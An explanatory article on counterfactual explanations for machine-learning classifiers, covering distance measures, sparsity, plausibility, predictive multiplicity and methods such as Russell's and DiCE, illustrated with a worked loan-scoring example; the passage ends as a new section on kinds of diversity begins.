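# Multiple counterfactual explanations and the meaning of an unchanged feature

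## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation states how an input to a predictive model would have to differ for the model to give another output. For example, if a bank's software rejects a person's loan application, the person might learn that the same application would have passed with a higher income. Counterfactual explanations are among the most popular ways of explaining a model's output, both in research and in practice, according to Artelt, Olsen and Tierney's *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) (XAI is short for explainable artificial intelligence).

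In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) contrast counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a decision, with the more familiar kind, which gives a reason for it. When Alice is refused a loan, the familiar explanation might be that she earns $20,000 a year, and a counterfactual one might be that she would have qualified on $35,000.

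The difference has some legal significance. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. According to the EU Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell such a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, but merely handing over the algorithm would not be a concise and intelligible explanation.

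### Classifiers, scores and the loan case

Most of the models in question are classifiers. A classifier takes a description of a case and assigns the case to one of a few classes, such as "approve" or "refuse". The description is a list of features, such as income, debt and years in the present job, each with a value. The instance is the input that needs explaining, such as one person's application.

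Many classifiers compute a numerical score and compare it with a threshold. In lending, the score might be an estimated probability of default. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) that a lender may also account for costs and benefits before applying the threshold, so that a fairly risky applicant still gets credit at a high enough interest rate. The inputs at which the output changes from one class to the other form the decision boundary, which separates refusals from approvals. This boundary is a line when there are two features and a surface when there are more, and for a neural network it may bend in ways that nobody can picture.

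An invented lender will serve as the example throughout. It scores each application with the formula

score = 0.5 × income + 2 × years in job − 0.4 × debt + 3 × region + 0 × weekday of application

and approves at 22 or more. Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and region is either 0 or 1. The weekday on which the application arrives is among the features, but its weight is zero, so it never matters. The applicant has an income of 40, three years in the job, a debt of 30 and lives in region 0. That makes 20 + 6 − 12 + 0 + 0 = 14, which is 8 points short.

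Anyone can see from this formula what would help, but real models are rarely this easy to read. Even the small neural network below has 941 weights, and much larger networks are common.

### The definition

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell gave the usual definition in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted to help people understand a decision made about them, contest it if it was wrong, and see what could lead to a better one next time, without explaining the model's internal logic. In their example, an applicant is told "You were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000" and that the lender would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000.

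A counterfactual explanation has the following general form. The model returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on. If those variables had instead been v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with every other variable unchanged, the model would have returned p′. The altered input is the counterfactual, and the set of changes that turns the instance into it is a route.

A great many altered inputs satisfy this. The applicant in the loan case would also have got the loan with an income of two million, which is true and no use to anyone. Wachter and colleagues therefore ask for the smallest change that does the job, and this turns the definition into an optimisation problem. Write x for the instance, x′ for a candidate counterfactual, f for the model, y′ for the desired output and d for a measure of distance:

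minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) = y′

The solution is the nearest counterfactual. For computation, Wachter and colleagues replace the strict condition with a penalty:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term grows as the model's output moves away from the target, and d grows as the candidate moves away from the instance. The program solves for x′, then raises λ to give the squared term more weight and solves again, repeating until the output is close enough to y′. Because the search can stop at a local minimum, the program runs it several times from random starting points and keeps the best result.

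This basic problem is still in wide use, but Artelt and colleagues add a caution about its solutions. Most existing methods are heuristics. They return an input that does change the output, usually with no guarantee that nothing nearer exists. In practice, then, "nearest" often means the nearest one that the search happened to find. (Amgoud and Cooper show that one can define counterfactuals in five distinct ways. Nearly all existing methods belong to the family described here, in which the new values change the output when the rest of the instance stays put.)

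### Measuring the distance

Everything now hangs on d. Adding up raw changes will not do, since a year in a job and a thousand euros of debt have no common unit. As a first choice, to be refined for each subject and task, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

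The MAD of a feature is the median distance of its values from their own median. Suppose five applicants have incomes of 25, 30, 40, 50 and 90. The median is 40, the distances from it are 15, 10, 0, 10 and 50, and the median of these distances is 10. If the richest applicant earned 900, the MAD would still be 10, but the standard deviation would rise sharply. A feature that varies a lot from person to person has a large MAD, so a given change in it counts for less.

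Suppose the MAD in the loan case is 10 for income, 2 for years in the job and 8 for debt. The applicant needs 8 more points and could gain them by changing any one of these features.

| Feature changed | From | To | Change ÷ MAD | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 56 | 16 ÷ 10 | 1.6 |
| Years in job | 3 | 7 | 4 ÷ 2 | 2.0 |
| Debt | 30 | 10 | 20 ÷ 8 | 2.5 |

With region left at 0, the nearest counterfactual is an income of 56. Region has only two values, so if more than half of past applicants live in the same region, its MAD is zero and the formula gives no finite distance for a move. Among the other three features, one unit of distance adds 5 points to the score through income, 4 through years in the job and 3.2 through debt, so no mix of them can reach the same score over a shorter distance. Without the division by MAD, changing years in the job would have been nearest merely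 because of the units, with a raw change of 4 compared with 16 for income and 20 for debt.

The formula also tends to leave most features unchanged, because it adds up absolute changes rather than their squares. This makes the result easier to put into a sentence. If the lender squared each scaled change before adding, the nearest counterfactual would be an income of about 47.8, about 4.2 years in the job and a debt of about 26. These are three small changes, whereas the sum of absolute changes gives a single larger one. Squaring penalizes large changes disproportionately, so the search makes smaller changes to many features.

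Wachter and colleagues demonstrate both effects on data about law students. Their network predicts first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and law school entrance exam score, and they search for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a GPA of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the search returned a GPA of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6 for this student, and a GPA of −1.6 for another. GPA has a much smaller range than exam scores, so even absurd changes to it added little to the distance. Scaling by the standard deviation gave the first student a counterfactual GPA of 2.9 and exam score of 34.1. With the MAD-weighted sum, the GPA stayed at 2.7 and only the exam score changed, to 34.9. This illustration uses five students and does not establish the best distance for any other purpose, but it shows how much the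 explanation depends on d, which is part of the method and not the model.

### What makes a counterfactual a good one

A counterfactual, by definition, produces the desired output. Researchers have proposed many other desirable properties, but *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) finds near consensus on only two of them, closeness to the instance and sparsity. A sparse counterfactual changes few features, which makes the explanation shorter and perhaps easier to act on.

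Plausibility is the degree to which a counterfactual resembles real data. The nearest point across the boundary may combine values that no actual person has. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) illustrate this in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* with two paths across a boundary, where the shorter ends outside the region that the training data occupy and the longer stays within it. Image classifiers are an extreme case. Wachter and colleagues observe that the same kind of search finds changes to a picture that people can barely see but that switch the label. The changed picture is very close to the original, but it probably lies slightly outside the space of real images, and a viewer would learn very little from it.

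A counterfactual should also be actionable, meaning that the person can make the changes it describes. In an example from Verma and colleagues, advice to become ten years younger is useless, however close the counterfactual is to the person's current situation. Actionability matters most when the aim is recourse, which is a person's ability to get a better decision by changing something about their situation. It matters less to someone who suspects that the lender recorded their age incorrectly, because a counterfactual about age could be the one they need.

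A method can include each of these properties in its optimisation problem, as an extra penalty or as a constraint on the search, but the properties conflict. Laugel and colleagues note that it is usually impossible to satisfy all of them fully, and that designers of methods seldom justify how they combine them. In the squared-distance calculation above, for example, the nearest counterfactual changes three features, and one that changed only a single feature would be farther away.

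### Claims about the model and claims about the world

"With an income of 56, the lender would have approved" is a causal claim in a narrow sense. Changing the input changes the output, and anyone with access to the model can check this by running it again. Fernández-Loría and colleagues stress that this doesn't necessarily imply anything about causes outside the computer system. The definition holds all other variables constant, but in the world other variables seldom stay constant when one changes.

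Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example in which changing one feature also changes another. A lender approves applicants whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, for a total of $200,000. A counterfactual that changes only salary puts it at $100,000. But suppose people in this position save 30 per cent of what they earn. A raise to $85,000 then adds $3,000 in savings, worth $15,000 in the formula, and the applicant qualifies. The counterfactual is correct about the model, but an applicant who took it as advice would seek a raise two and a half times as large as necessary. In other cases the side effects count against the applicant, who follows the counterfactual and does not get the result.

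A counterfactual can also change the model's output without changing the fact that the model is supposed to predict. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Because the model relies on symptoms, a counterfactual may amount to advice to take cough drops, which would get the visitor in but leave them as infectious as before. Likewise, a change that takes the loan applicant over 22 points does not necessarily make the applicant more likely to repay.

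Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience, and because a person who only wants to check the data for errors doesn't need one. This defence seems fair when the person wants to check or contest a decision. It is weaker when they want to plan what to do next. Planning also depends on the lender keeping the same model until the person reapplies.

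### Feature attributions, and what a counterfactual leaves open

People also confuse counterfactuals with feature attributions, which give every feature a number for its share in the output. For a formula like the lender's, the simplest attribution is the list of terms: 20 for income, 6 for years, −12 for debt and 0 for the rest, adding up to 14. SHAP, a widely used method, compares the case with a background set of other cases. Its numbers add up to the difference between this case's output and the average output over that set, as Albini, Sharma and colleagues explain in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023). A single counterfactual shows only which features to change and to what, without ranking them.

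The list of terms and the counterfactual cannot replace each other. In the list, only debt lowers the score, yet the nearest counterfactual leaves debt unchanged and raises income. The applicant, who does not know the threshold, also cannot tell from the list alone whether paying off some of the debt would be enough. Fernández-Loría and colleagues raise the same problem with a credit refusal in which income and loan amount have the largest weights. Changing either one might be enough, or the applicant might have to change both, and even that might not be enough.

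An attribution does, however, cover features that none of the three routes changes. If a quarter of the background applicants live in region 1, SHAP gives region −0.75 for this applicant and gives the weekday 0. The routes alone don't distinguish these features, although region can move the score by 3 points and the weekday cannot move it at all. A set of counterfactuals therefore raises two questions. The first is what the applicant gains from seeing the routes through years and debt as well as the one through income. The second is what we can learn about the model from an unchanged feature, one with the same value in the instance and in every counterfactual shown. Wachter and colleagues warned, with protected attributes such as race in mind, that the lack of change is not evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

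## Why one prediction has many counterfactuals

In the loan case, with region left at 0, the lender approves the applicant whenever 0.5 × income + 2 × years in job − 0.4 × debt is at least 22. An income of 56 is enough with nothing else changed. So is an income of 57, an income of 48 with five years in the job, or an income of 50 with a debt of 22.5. Every point on the approved side of the decision boundary is a valid counterfactual, and there are infinitely many because income and debt can take any value within a range. The definition alone is not enough to choose one, so a ranking is needed.

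Amgoud and Cooper prove a general version of this. They consider procedures that always return at least one set of changes, each of which introduces only values the instance doesn't already have and changes the output. Any such procedure amounts to ranking all possible sets of changes, with those that change the output above those that don't, and returning the top-ranked set or sets. The ranking can be based on distance, for example, or on the number of changed features.

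More than one counterfactual can rank first. In Amgoud and Cooper's example, a model picks an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On a hot day, with a friend who likes climbing, it picks the beach. It would have picked the mountains in mild weather and the cinema in freezing weather. Both counterfactuals change only the weather, so they tie when ranked by the number of changed features. A distance measure that puts hot closer to mild than to freezing breaks the tie in favour of mild weather.

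### The choice of distance

Most methods rank counterfactuals by distance, so the ranking depends heavily on which distance measure they use. The applicant in the loan case needs 8 more points. The table shows the changes in the nearest counterfactual under each of four measures, with region fixed.

| Distance measure | Income | Years in job | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes, each divided by its MAD | +16 | 0 | 0 |
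| Sum of absolute changes, unscaled | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| Euclidean distance, unscaled | +0.91 | +3.63 | −0.73 |
| Largest single change, each divided by its MAD | +6.6 | +1.3 | −5.2 |

As before, dropping the division by MAD moves the whole change from income to years. Minimizing Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, spreads the change over the features in proportion to their weights. Each feature changes by 8 × its weight ÷ (0.5² + 2² + 0.4²), which gives the figures in the third row.

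Even after scaling, which counterfactual is nearest depends on data about other people. Suppose the lender's past applicants had more similar incomes, with a MAD of 7 instead of 10. The income route would then have a length of 16 ÷ 7, or about 2.3, and the years route, at 2.0, would be the nearest. The explanation would change even though the model and the applicant stayed the same.

Researchers measure the distance between an input and its counterfactual in many ways. *GeCo* (2021), a system for computing counterfactuals quickly, normally scales each feature by its range, though it mentions the median absolute deviation and the standard deviation as alternatives. It then takes a weighted combination of the number of changed features, the sum of the changes and the largest change. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) lists other measures from earlier work,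 including edit distance and Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together.

### Criteria that conflict

Suppose the lender wants a counterfactual that is sparse as well as close. It measures closeness by Euclidean distance, with each change divided by its MAD, and adds a fixed penalty for every feature changed. The best candidates with three, two and one changed features lie at distances of 1.12, 1.25 and 1.60. Their totals depend on the penalty:

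| Penalty per feature | Income 47.8, years 4.2, debt 26 | Income 49.8, years 4.6 | Income 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **1.42** | 1.45 | 1.70 |
| 0.2 | 1.72 | **1.65** | 1.80 |
| 0.4 | 2.32 | 2.05 | **2.00** |

In each row, the applicant would see the counterfactual with the lowest total, shown in bold. Neither the model nor the data determines the right penalty.

Some methods avoid weights by ranking the criteria by priority, but then the result depends on the order. Putting closeness first gives the three-feature counterfactual here, and putting sparsity first gives the income of 56. In a small experiment, Laugel and colleagues kept the same two criteria, closeness to the instance and location in a dense region of the data, and varied only how they combined them. For one instance in an artificial two-dimensional dataset and one in a Boston housing dataset, they tried a weighted sum, closeness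 subject to a minimum density, density subject to a maximum distance, and each criterion alone. The resulting counterfactuals were scattered across the data, in regions where the decision boundary looked quite different. The choice of combination can therefore change the counterfactual, though two instances are too few to show how often it does.

Laugel and colleagues also worry that a weighted sum may return a compromise, a counterfactual that is middling on every criterion. A lay recipient is unlikely to realise that, for instance, some realism was lost to gain some closeness.

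The alternative to a compromise is the Pareto front, the set of candidates for which any improvement on one criterion means getting worse on another. All three candidates in the table belong to it. The front can be large. In an example from Interpretable Machine Learning's lecture slides *Counterfactual Explanations (CEs) Methods & Discussion*, a model gave a credit applicant a 34 per cent probability of being a good risk. A method that optimises four criteria separately returned 69 valid counterfactuals for this applicant. All of them changed the duration of the loan, and many also changed the amount.

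Plausibility conflicts with closeness because restricting a search to realistic inputs can never bring the nearest counterfactual closer and often pushes it farther away. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) give an example in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*. A credit applicant had been 30 to 59 days late with a payment three times and more than 90 days late four times, but never 60 to 89 days late. A method that looked for the smallest change recommended one fewer 30-to-59-day delay and two more 60-to-89-day delays. A method that kept to the pattern of real data recommended no late payments at all and a slightly higher income, which is a much bigger change but describes a person who might exist.

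### Ties, local minima and chance

Fixing the distance and the criteria does not guarantee a single nearest counterfactual. If the MAD of income in the loan case were 8, the income route and the years route would both have a length of 2.0. Any mixture of the two, such as 8 more in income and two more years in the job, would also have a length of 2.0, so the applicant would have infinitely many nearest counterfactuals.

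Exact ties are probably rare in real data, but near-ties cause problems too. A model might label body temperatures between 36 and 38 °C as normal and all others as abnormal. For a patient at 36.9 °C, the nearest abnormal temperature is just below 36, and for a patient at 37.1 °C, it is just above 38. The two patients are almost identical, yet one explanation lowers the temperature and the other raises it. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) proves that minimising Euclidean distance cannot in general rule this out, however close the two inputs are.

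With a neural network, the search also introduces variation, because the local minimum where it stops depends on where it starts. Many methods make random choices as well, and Laugel and colleagues note that such a method may return different explanations when run twice with the same settings. Fixing the random seed (the number from which the program generates its random choices) makes the result repeatable, but a different seed would have been equally legitimate.

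### Several equally accurate models

So far the model has stayed the same, but a lender could usually have trained others that predict past repayments about equally well. Predictive multiplicity occurs when models that are about equally accurate disagree on individual cases.

Suppose a second model in the loan case is as accurate as the first, also approves at 22, and uses the formula

score = 0.4 × income + 3 × years in job − 0.4 × debt + 3 × region

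The applicant scores 13 and gets a refusal from this model too. However, the routes that worked for the first model do not all work for the second:

| Route | Score, first model | Score, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Income to 56 | 22 | 19.4 (refused) |
| Years in job to 7 | 22 | 25 |
| Debt to 10 | 22 | 21 (refused) |

The two models give the applicant the same prediction but different counterfactuals, because their boundaries run in different directions near the applicant. Nearest counterfactuals are especially fragile because they lie right on the first model's boundary, so they fail wherever the second model is even slightly stricter. Satisfying both models requires a larger change. The nearest counterfactual that does so raises income to about 48.6 and years in the job to about 4.9. Its MAD-weighted distance is 1.79, compared with 1.6 for the first model alone and 1.5 for the second.

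Small differences in training can change the counterfactuals for a prediction. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) trained 200 neural networks on the same artificial data, varying only the random seed. They kept the best 3 per cent, whose accuracy ranged from 93.3 to 93.6 per cent. In some cases the nearest decision boundary shifted considerably from one network to the next. They also point out that this can happen where the networks all make the same prediction, so models that agree on a person's decision may disagree on the person's recourse.

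An early attempt to put a limit on the cost came from Pawelczyk and colleagues in 2020. They asked how far, on average, refused people would have to move to satisfy two classifiers f and g at once. In the simplest case, with linear classifiers, their bound has the form

expected cost ≤ α × [A(f) + A(g) + E|f(x) − g(x)|]

Here α is a constant that relates scores to distances, and A(f) and A(g) depend on each classifier's errors and on the cost of recourse under that classifier alone. The last term is the average gap between the two scores among people whom at least one classifier refuses. The bound rises as this gap grows, even if the two classifiers have the same overall accuracy. But it is an upper limit on an average, so it is not much use to a single applicant. In the loan case, the two models differ by only one point on the applicant, but two of the three routes still fail.

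Pawelczyk and colleagues also generated counterfactuals for one model on two credit datasets and checked whether they remained valid for other models of similar accuracy. Counterfactuals that stayed close to real data required larger changes than the minimal ones but usually remained valid more often. This was some of the first evidence that the smallest change is not always the best one to recommend.

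Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, took 24 linear models of German credit data and limited each refused person's changes to a Euclidean distance of 2 in standardised features. On average, 92.5 per cent of people could satisfy any one model within that limit. For 64.4 per cent, every model could be satisfied, though perhaps by a different route for each, and 57.2 per cent had a single route that satisfied all 24. Most of the drop from 92.5 to 57.2 per cent therefore came from the strictest models being out of reach, and a smaller part from the models requiring different changes. With a limit of 5, nearly everyone had a single route that satisfied all the models. Jabbari makes some sets of models differ by training them on subsets of the features, so these drops may be larger than a lender would see among its own candidate models.

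Jabbari also tested a method that finds the nearest point that 12 neural networks all accept. When the resulting points were tested on 50 more networks with the same architecture, at most 2 per cent were accepted by all 50. The method had left almost no margin for networks other than the original 12.

If no route satisfies every model, someone has to decide how many models are enough. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025), a paper from the AI conference IJCAI, formally distinguishes counterfactuals that work for all the models from those that work for only some. In its example, three equally good models refuse a loan. Asking for less than £10,000 would change one model's decision, while repaying over more than ten years would change all three. Each is a single change, so the two can't be ranked by distance, but the second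 is plainly the safer advice. Satisfying more models may require a larger change. In a medical example in the same paper, leaving one past case out of the records changes two of three clinicians' models, and changing all three requires leaving out two cases.

That paper applies its definitions to computational argumentation, a family of formal methods for resolving conflicts between statements, but does not use argumentation to choose the counterfactual. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2025) does, treating each model and each model's counterfactual as an argument. Two models conflict if they make different predictions, and a model conflicts with a counterfactual that does not work on it. The method looks for a group of models and counterfactuals without such conflicts, and takes both the decision and the recourse from that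 group. A simple majority vote would settle the decision first, and might leave the applicant with a counterfactual that does not work on some of the models in the majority.

### The "Rashomon effect" and the "disagreement problem"

Writers on counterfactuals often call all of this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event, but they use the name for different things. The statistician Leo Breiman used it in 2001 for cases where many models fit the same data about equally well. Brunet and colleagues follow this usage and reserve "underspecification" for the narrower case where the models differ only in their random seed. A Rashomon set is a set of models whose performance is close to the best. Jiang and colleagues treat "Rashomon effect" as another name for predictive multiplicity, which adds the condition that the models disagree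 on individual cases.

*Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) and the Interpretable Machine Learning slides also use the term when there is only one model, to mean that the same input has several valid counterfactuals. A lender that commits permanently to one model therefore removes the multiplicity that comes from having several models, but an applicant can still have several valid counterfactuals under that model.

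The "disagreement problem" is a separate issue that arises when several explanation methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction by the same model, as when one attribution method ranks income first and another ranks debt first. Counterfactual algorithms also disagree, and researchers have measured how much across 40 datasets. The causes are those described above for a single model, namely different distances, different ways of combining criteria, and search.

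### Could a better distance restore a single answer?

One might object that a prediction has many counterfactuals only because the distance measure was poorly chosen. If the lender found the right measure, there would be one nearest counterfactual, and that would be the explanation. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* says researchers commonly take this approach by choosing a formal definition that enforces uniqueness.

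In *ElliCE*, Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) present a method that finds the nearest counterfactual valid for a range of near-optimal models. They prove that this counterfactual is unique if the distance is Euclidean and the region of valid counterfactuals is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If two different points were both nearest, the point halfway between them would also be valid and would be nearer still, which is a contradiction. The loan case meets both conditions if the lender uses Euclidean distance. Under the MAD-weighted sum, the halfway point is not always nearer, which is why that distance could produce a tie. For neural networks, Turbal and colleagues note that the valid region in the space of inputs need not be convex, so their guarantee does not carry over.

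But a unique answer is not necessarily the right one. Unscaled Euclidean distance and Euclidean distance scaled by MAD each give the applicant exactly one nearest counterfactual. The first counterfactual mostly adds years in the job, while the second changes income the most. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Wachter and colleagues observe that philosophers have long debated how to measure the distance between possible worlds and have not reached a consensus. A distance designed for one problem might do better, but *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that such a distance is inherently hard to formalise, and that a method using one tends to score badly on benchmarks based on the standard distances.

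The objection is most persuasive when the only purpose is recourse. If the lender knew how much money, time and effort each change would take for this particular applicant, it could use that burden as the distance, and the nearest counterfactual would have a good claim to be the best advice. Lenders seldom know this. An applicant who expects an inheritance can pay off debt easily, and one who expects a promotion can wait for a higher income, but their application forms might be identical. The purpose can also differ. The Interpretable Machine Learning slides note that sparsity suits an end user but not an auditor looking for bias in the model. A well-chosen distance can therefore give a single answer for one person, one purpose and one model, provided there are no ties. Wachter and colleagues, who introduced the nearest counterfactual, thought that several different ones would often be more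 informative.

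## Methods that produce a set of different counterfactuals

The simplest way to get a set is to run Wachter and colleagues' search from several random starting points, as their program already does, but keep every result instead of only the best. With a neural network, the results may be different local minima, each of which may show a different way to change the prediction.

Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, explains why this fails for linear models such as the lender's formula. When the score is linear, the quantity that the search minimises is convex, so its graph is shaped like a single bowl. Every search ends at the bottom of the bowl, wherever it starts. In the loan case, a hundred runs would all return an income of 56. If the MAD of income were 8, which produces the tie described earlier, the bottom of the bowl would be flat and the runs might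 stop at different mixtures of income and years, but none would reach the debt route.

Restarts do better with neural networks, but not reliably. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, tested them on small networks trained on four datasets. With data from LendingClub, an online lender, nearly all the results were valid and distinct. When they requested ten counterfactuals with COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States, most were duplicates or failed to change the output. Even the LendingClub counterfactuals hardly differed from one another in their categorical features, such as the purpose of the loan.

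### Forbidding the changes already made

Russell's method works for linear models. It finds the nearest counterfactual, forbids the changes made in that counterfactual, and solves the problem again. It adds the prohibitions one at a time and drops any that leaves the problem with no solution. It stops when a new counterfactual is the same as the previous one.

In the loan case, with region left at 0, it would go as follows:

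| Round | Features free to change | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income, years, debt | Income 56 |
| 2 | Years, debt | Years 7 |
| 3 | Debt | Debt 10 |
| 4 | Debt, because forbidding it leaves no solution | Debt 10 again, so the process stops |

The method found all three counterfactuals that change only one feature, in order of distance, and stopped by itself. "Different" here means that each counterfactual makes, where possible, a change that no earlier one made.

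In the credit data that Russell used, one feature holds either the number of months since the person last fell behind on a payment or a code: −7 if this has never happened, −8 if there is no usable record and −9 if the credit bureau has no record at all. The step from −7 to −8 is numerically as small as the step from 7 months to 8, but it changes what the value means. Russell therefore splits the feature into one number and a yes-or-no variable for each code, with a constraint that exactly one of the alternatives applies. Without the constraint, a search could return a person who has never missed a payment and also missed one seven months ago.

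The yes-or-no variables must be 0 or 1, which makes this a mixed integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such problems exactly, so for a linear model the result is the nearest counterfactual. For two-valued features whose MAD is zero, such as region in the loan case, Russell uses a rescaled standard deviation instead. The prohibitions apply to kinds of change, so if one counterfactual changes the number of months, later ones may not change that number but may still switch the feature to a code.

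Russell tried the method on data about homeowners' credit lines that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, had released for a public challenge. A logistic regression with 23 original features rated people "bad" if they were likely to fall 90 days behind and "good" otherwise. Some of the explanations were short and useful. For example, one person rated "bad" had no external risk estimate on file. According to the explanation, an estimate of 72 would have been enough to change the rating, so the person would know which record to chase.

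Most people rated "bad" got a much longer list than the law students, whose lists had one to three entries. One list has nine entries, which change 2, 2, 3, 3, 1, 4, 4, 6 and 11 features. These counts don't rise steadily because the method orders entries by distance, not by how many features they change. The fifth entry changes only the average age of the person's accounts, from 78 months to 298. No counterfactual can be sparser, but this one would take the person many years to achieve. For a very similar person, the last entry changes 13 features and includes an oldest account opened 803 months (almost 67 years) ago.

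Russell reports the full lists for completeness but advises against showing consumers the later entries, which become longer and less diverse. If a group of large changes brings a person almost to the decision boundary and no other changes can replace them, the method has to drop any prohibition on them. They then reappear in every later entry, while only minor features vary. This happens because the greedy procedure settles each counterfactual before searching for the next. However, the two similar people received very similar lists, which Russell counts as a merit because a person whose data change slowly should not get a completely new explanation every month.

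### One objective for the whole set

Mothilal and colleagues' method, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), chooses all the counterfactuals together. It works for any differentiable model, which includes most neural networks. For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ of an instance x, it solves

minimise (1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The three terms cover validity, closeness and diversity. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set their relative importance, and Mothilal and colleagues chose 0.5 and 1 after trying various values.

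The validity term, yloss, is a hinge loss. For an approval it equals max(0, 1 − logit), where the logit is the model's raw score and is zero at the decision boundary. The loss is 1 at the boundary, falls to zero when the logit reaches 1, and stays at zero beyond that. Mothilal and colleagues preferred this to the squared difference between the predicted probability and 1, which keeps pushing the counterfactual deeper into the approved region and so makes it harder to achieve.

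The closeness term is the average distance from the instance.

The diversity term is the determinant of a table K with one row and one column for each counterfactual. Its entries are

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

An entry is 1 when two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Each counterfactual is at distance 0 from itself, so the diagonal consists of ones. For two counterfactuals at distance d, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they coincide and approaches 1 as d grows. For three, with a, b and c as the off-diagonal entries, it is

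det(K) = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

If any two of the three counterfactuals are identical, the table has two identical rows and its determinant is zero. A single duplicate therefore reduces the whole set's diversity score to zero, whereas it would only lower an average of the pairwise distances.

If distance in the loan case is the sum of the changes in MAD units (DiCE averages over the features instead), the three single-feature routes have lengths of 1.6, 2.0 and 2.5. Each route changes a different feature, so the distance between any two is the sum of their lengths, which gives 3.6, 4.1 and 4.5. The entries of the table are then 1/4.6, 1/5.1 and 1/5.5, or about 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18, and the determinant is about 0.90. Incomes of 56, 57 and 58 are only 0.1 or 0.2 apart, so their entries are 0.91, 0.91 and 0.83, and the determinant is about 0.03.

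The whole objective also favours the three routes, though by less. Treat the score minus 22 as the logit.

| Set | Validity loss | 0.5 × average distance | Determinant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 56; years 7; debt 10 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| Incomes of 56, 57 and 58 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 1.32 |
| Income 58; years 7.5; debt 7.5 | 0.00 | 1.14 | 0.91 | 0.23 |

In the last row, each route goes one point past the threshold, to a score of 23. This adds a little distance but removes the validity loss, so DiCE would select these routes over the ones that end exactly at 22. The margin also gives some protection if the lender later switches to a slightly stricter model.

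DiCE minimises the objective by gradient descent from random starting points, so two runs may return different sets. The objective does not include sparsity, so after the search DiCE restores the original values of continuous features that changed only a little, one by one, for as long as the output stays changed. A user can also limit the range of a feature or list the features that may change.

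In the 2020 experiments, Mothilal and colleagues requested up to ten counterfactuals for each of 500 people per dataset. Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, whatever the number requested. On the COMPAS data, no rival method for neural networks produced more than six such counterfactuals for anyone. On the LendingClub data, DiCE's sets of ten were up to eleven times as diverse in their continuous features as the rivals' sets. DiCE's counterfactuals were also farther from the instance, as expected of a method that spreads its results out. On linear models, DiCE produced more diverse sets than Russell's method on every dataset, and on two of them its counterfactuals were also closer and sparser. A less greedy search thus seems to have had advantages.

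Some of the counterfactuals were odd. In the 1994 census data, a single woman of 22 had finished high school and earned less than $50,000. Her first counterfactual was a married man of 65 with a master's degree. Nearly 80 per cent of the counterfactuals for this dataset changed the person's education, and more than a third of those were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without raising the person's age. Mothilal and colleagues suggest filtering out such cases afterwards with rules about cause and effect.

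The DiCE paper also tests whether a set of counterfactuals conveys the shape of the decision boundary. A simple program stood in for a human reader, giving each new case the label of the nearest example it was given, either the instance or one of the counterfactuals. With four counterfactuals from the census data, the program identified nearby cases on the approved side with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.44, compared with 0.19 for LIME, an attribution method. But sets from random restarts did about as well as DiCE's on most of the datasets, so the diversity term contributed little to the advantage over LIME.

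### Four meanings of "different"

Russell's method and DiCE use different definitions of diversity. Laugel and colleagues reviewed 33 methods and distinguished three broad types of diversity, one of which covers two measures.

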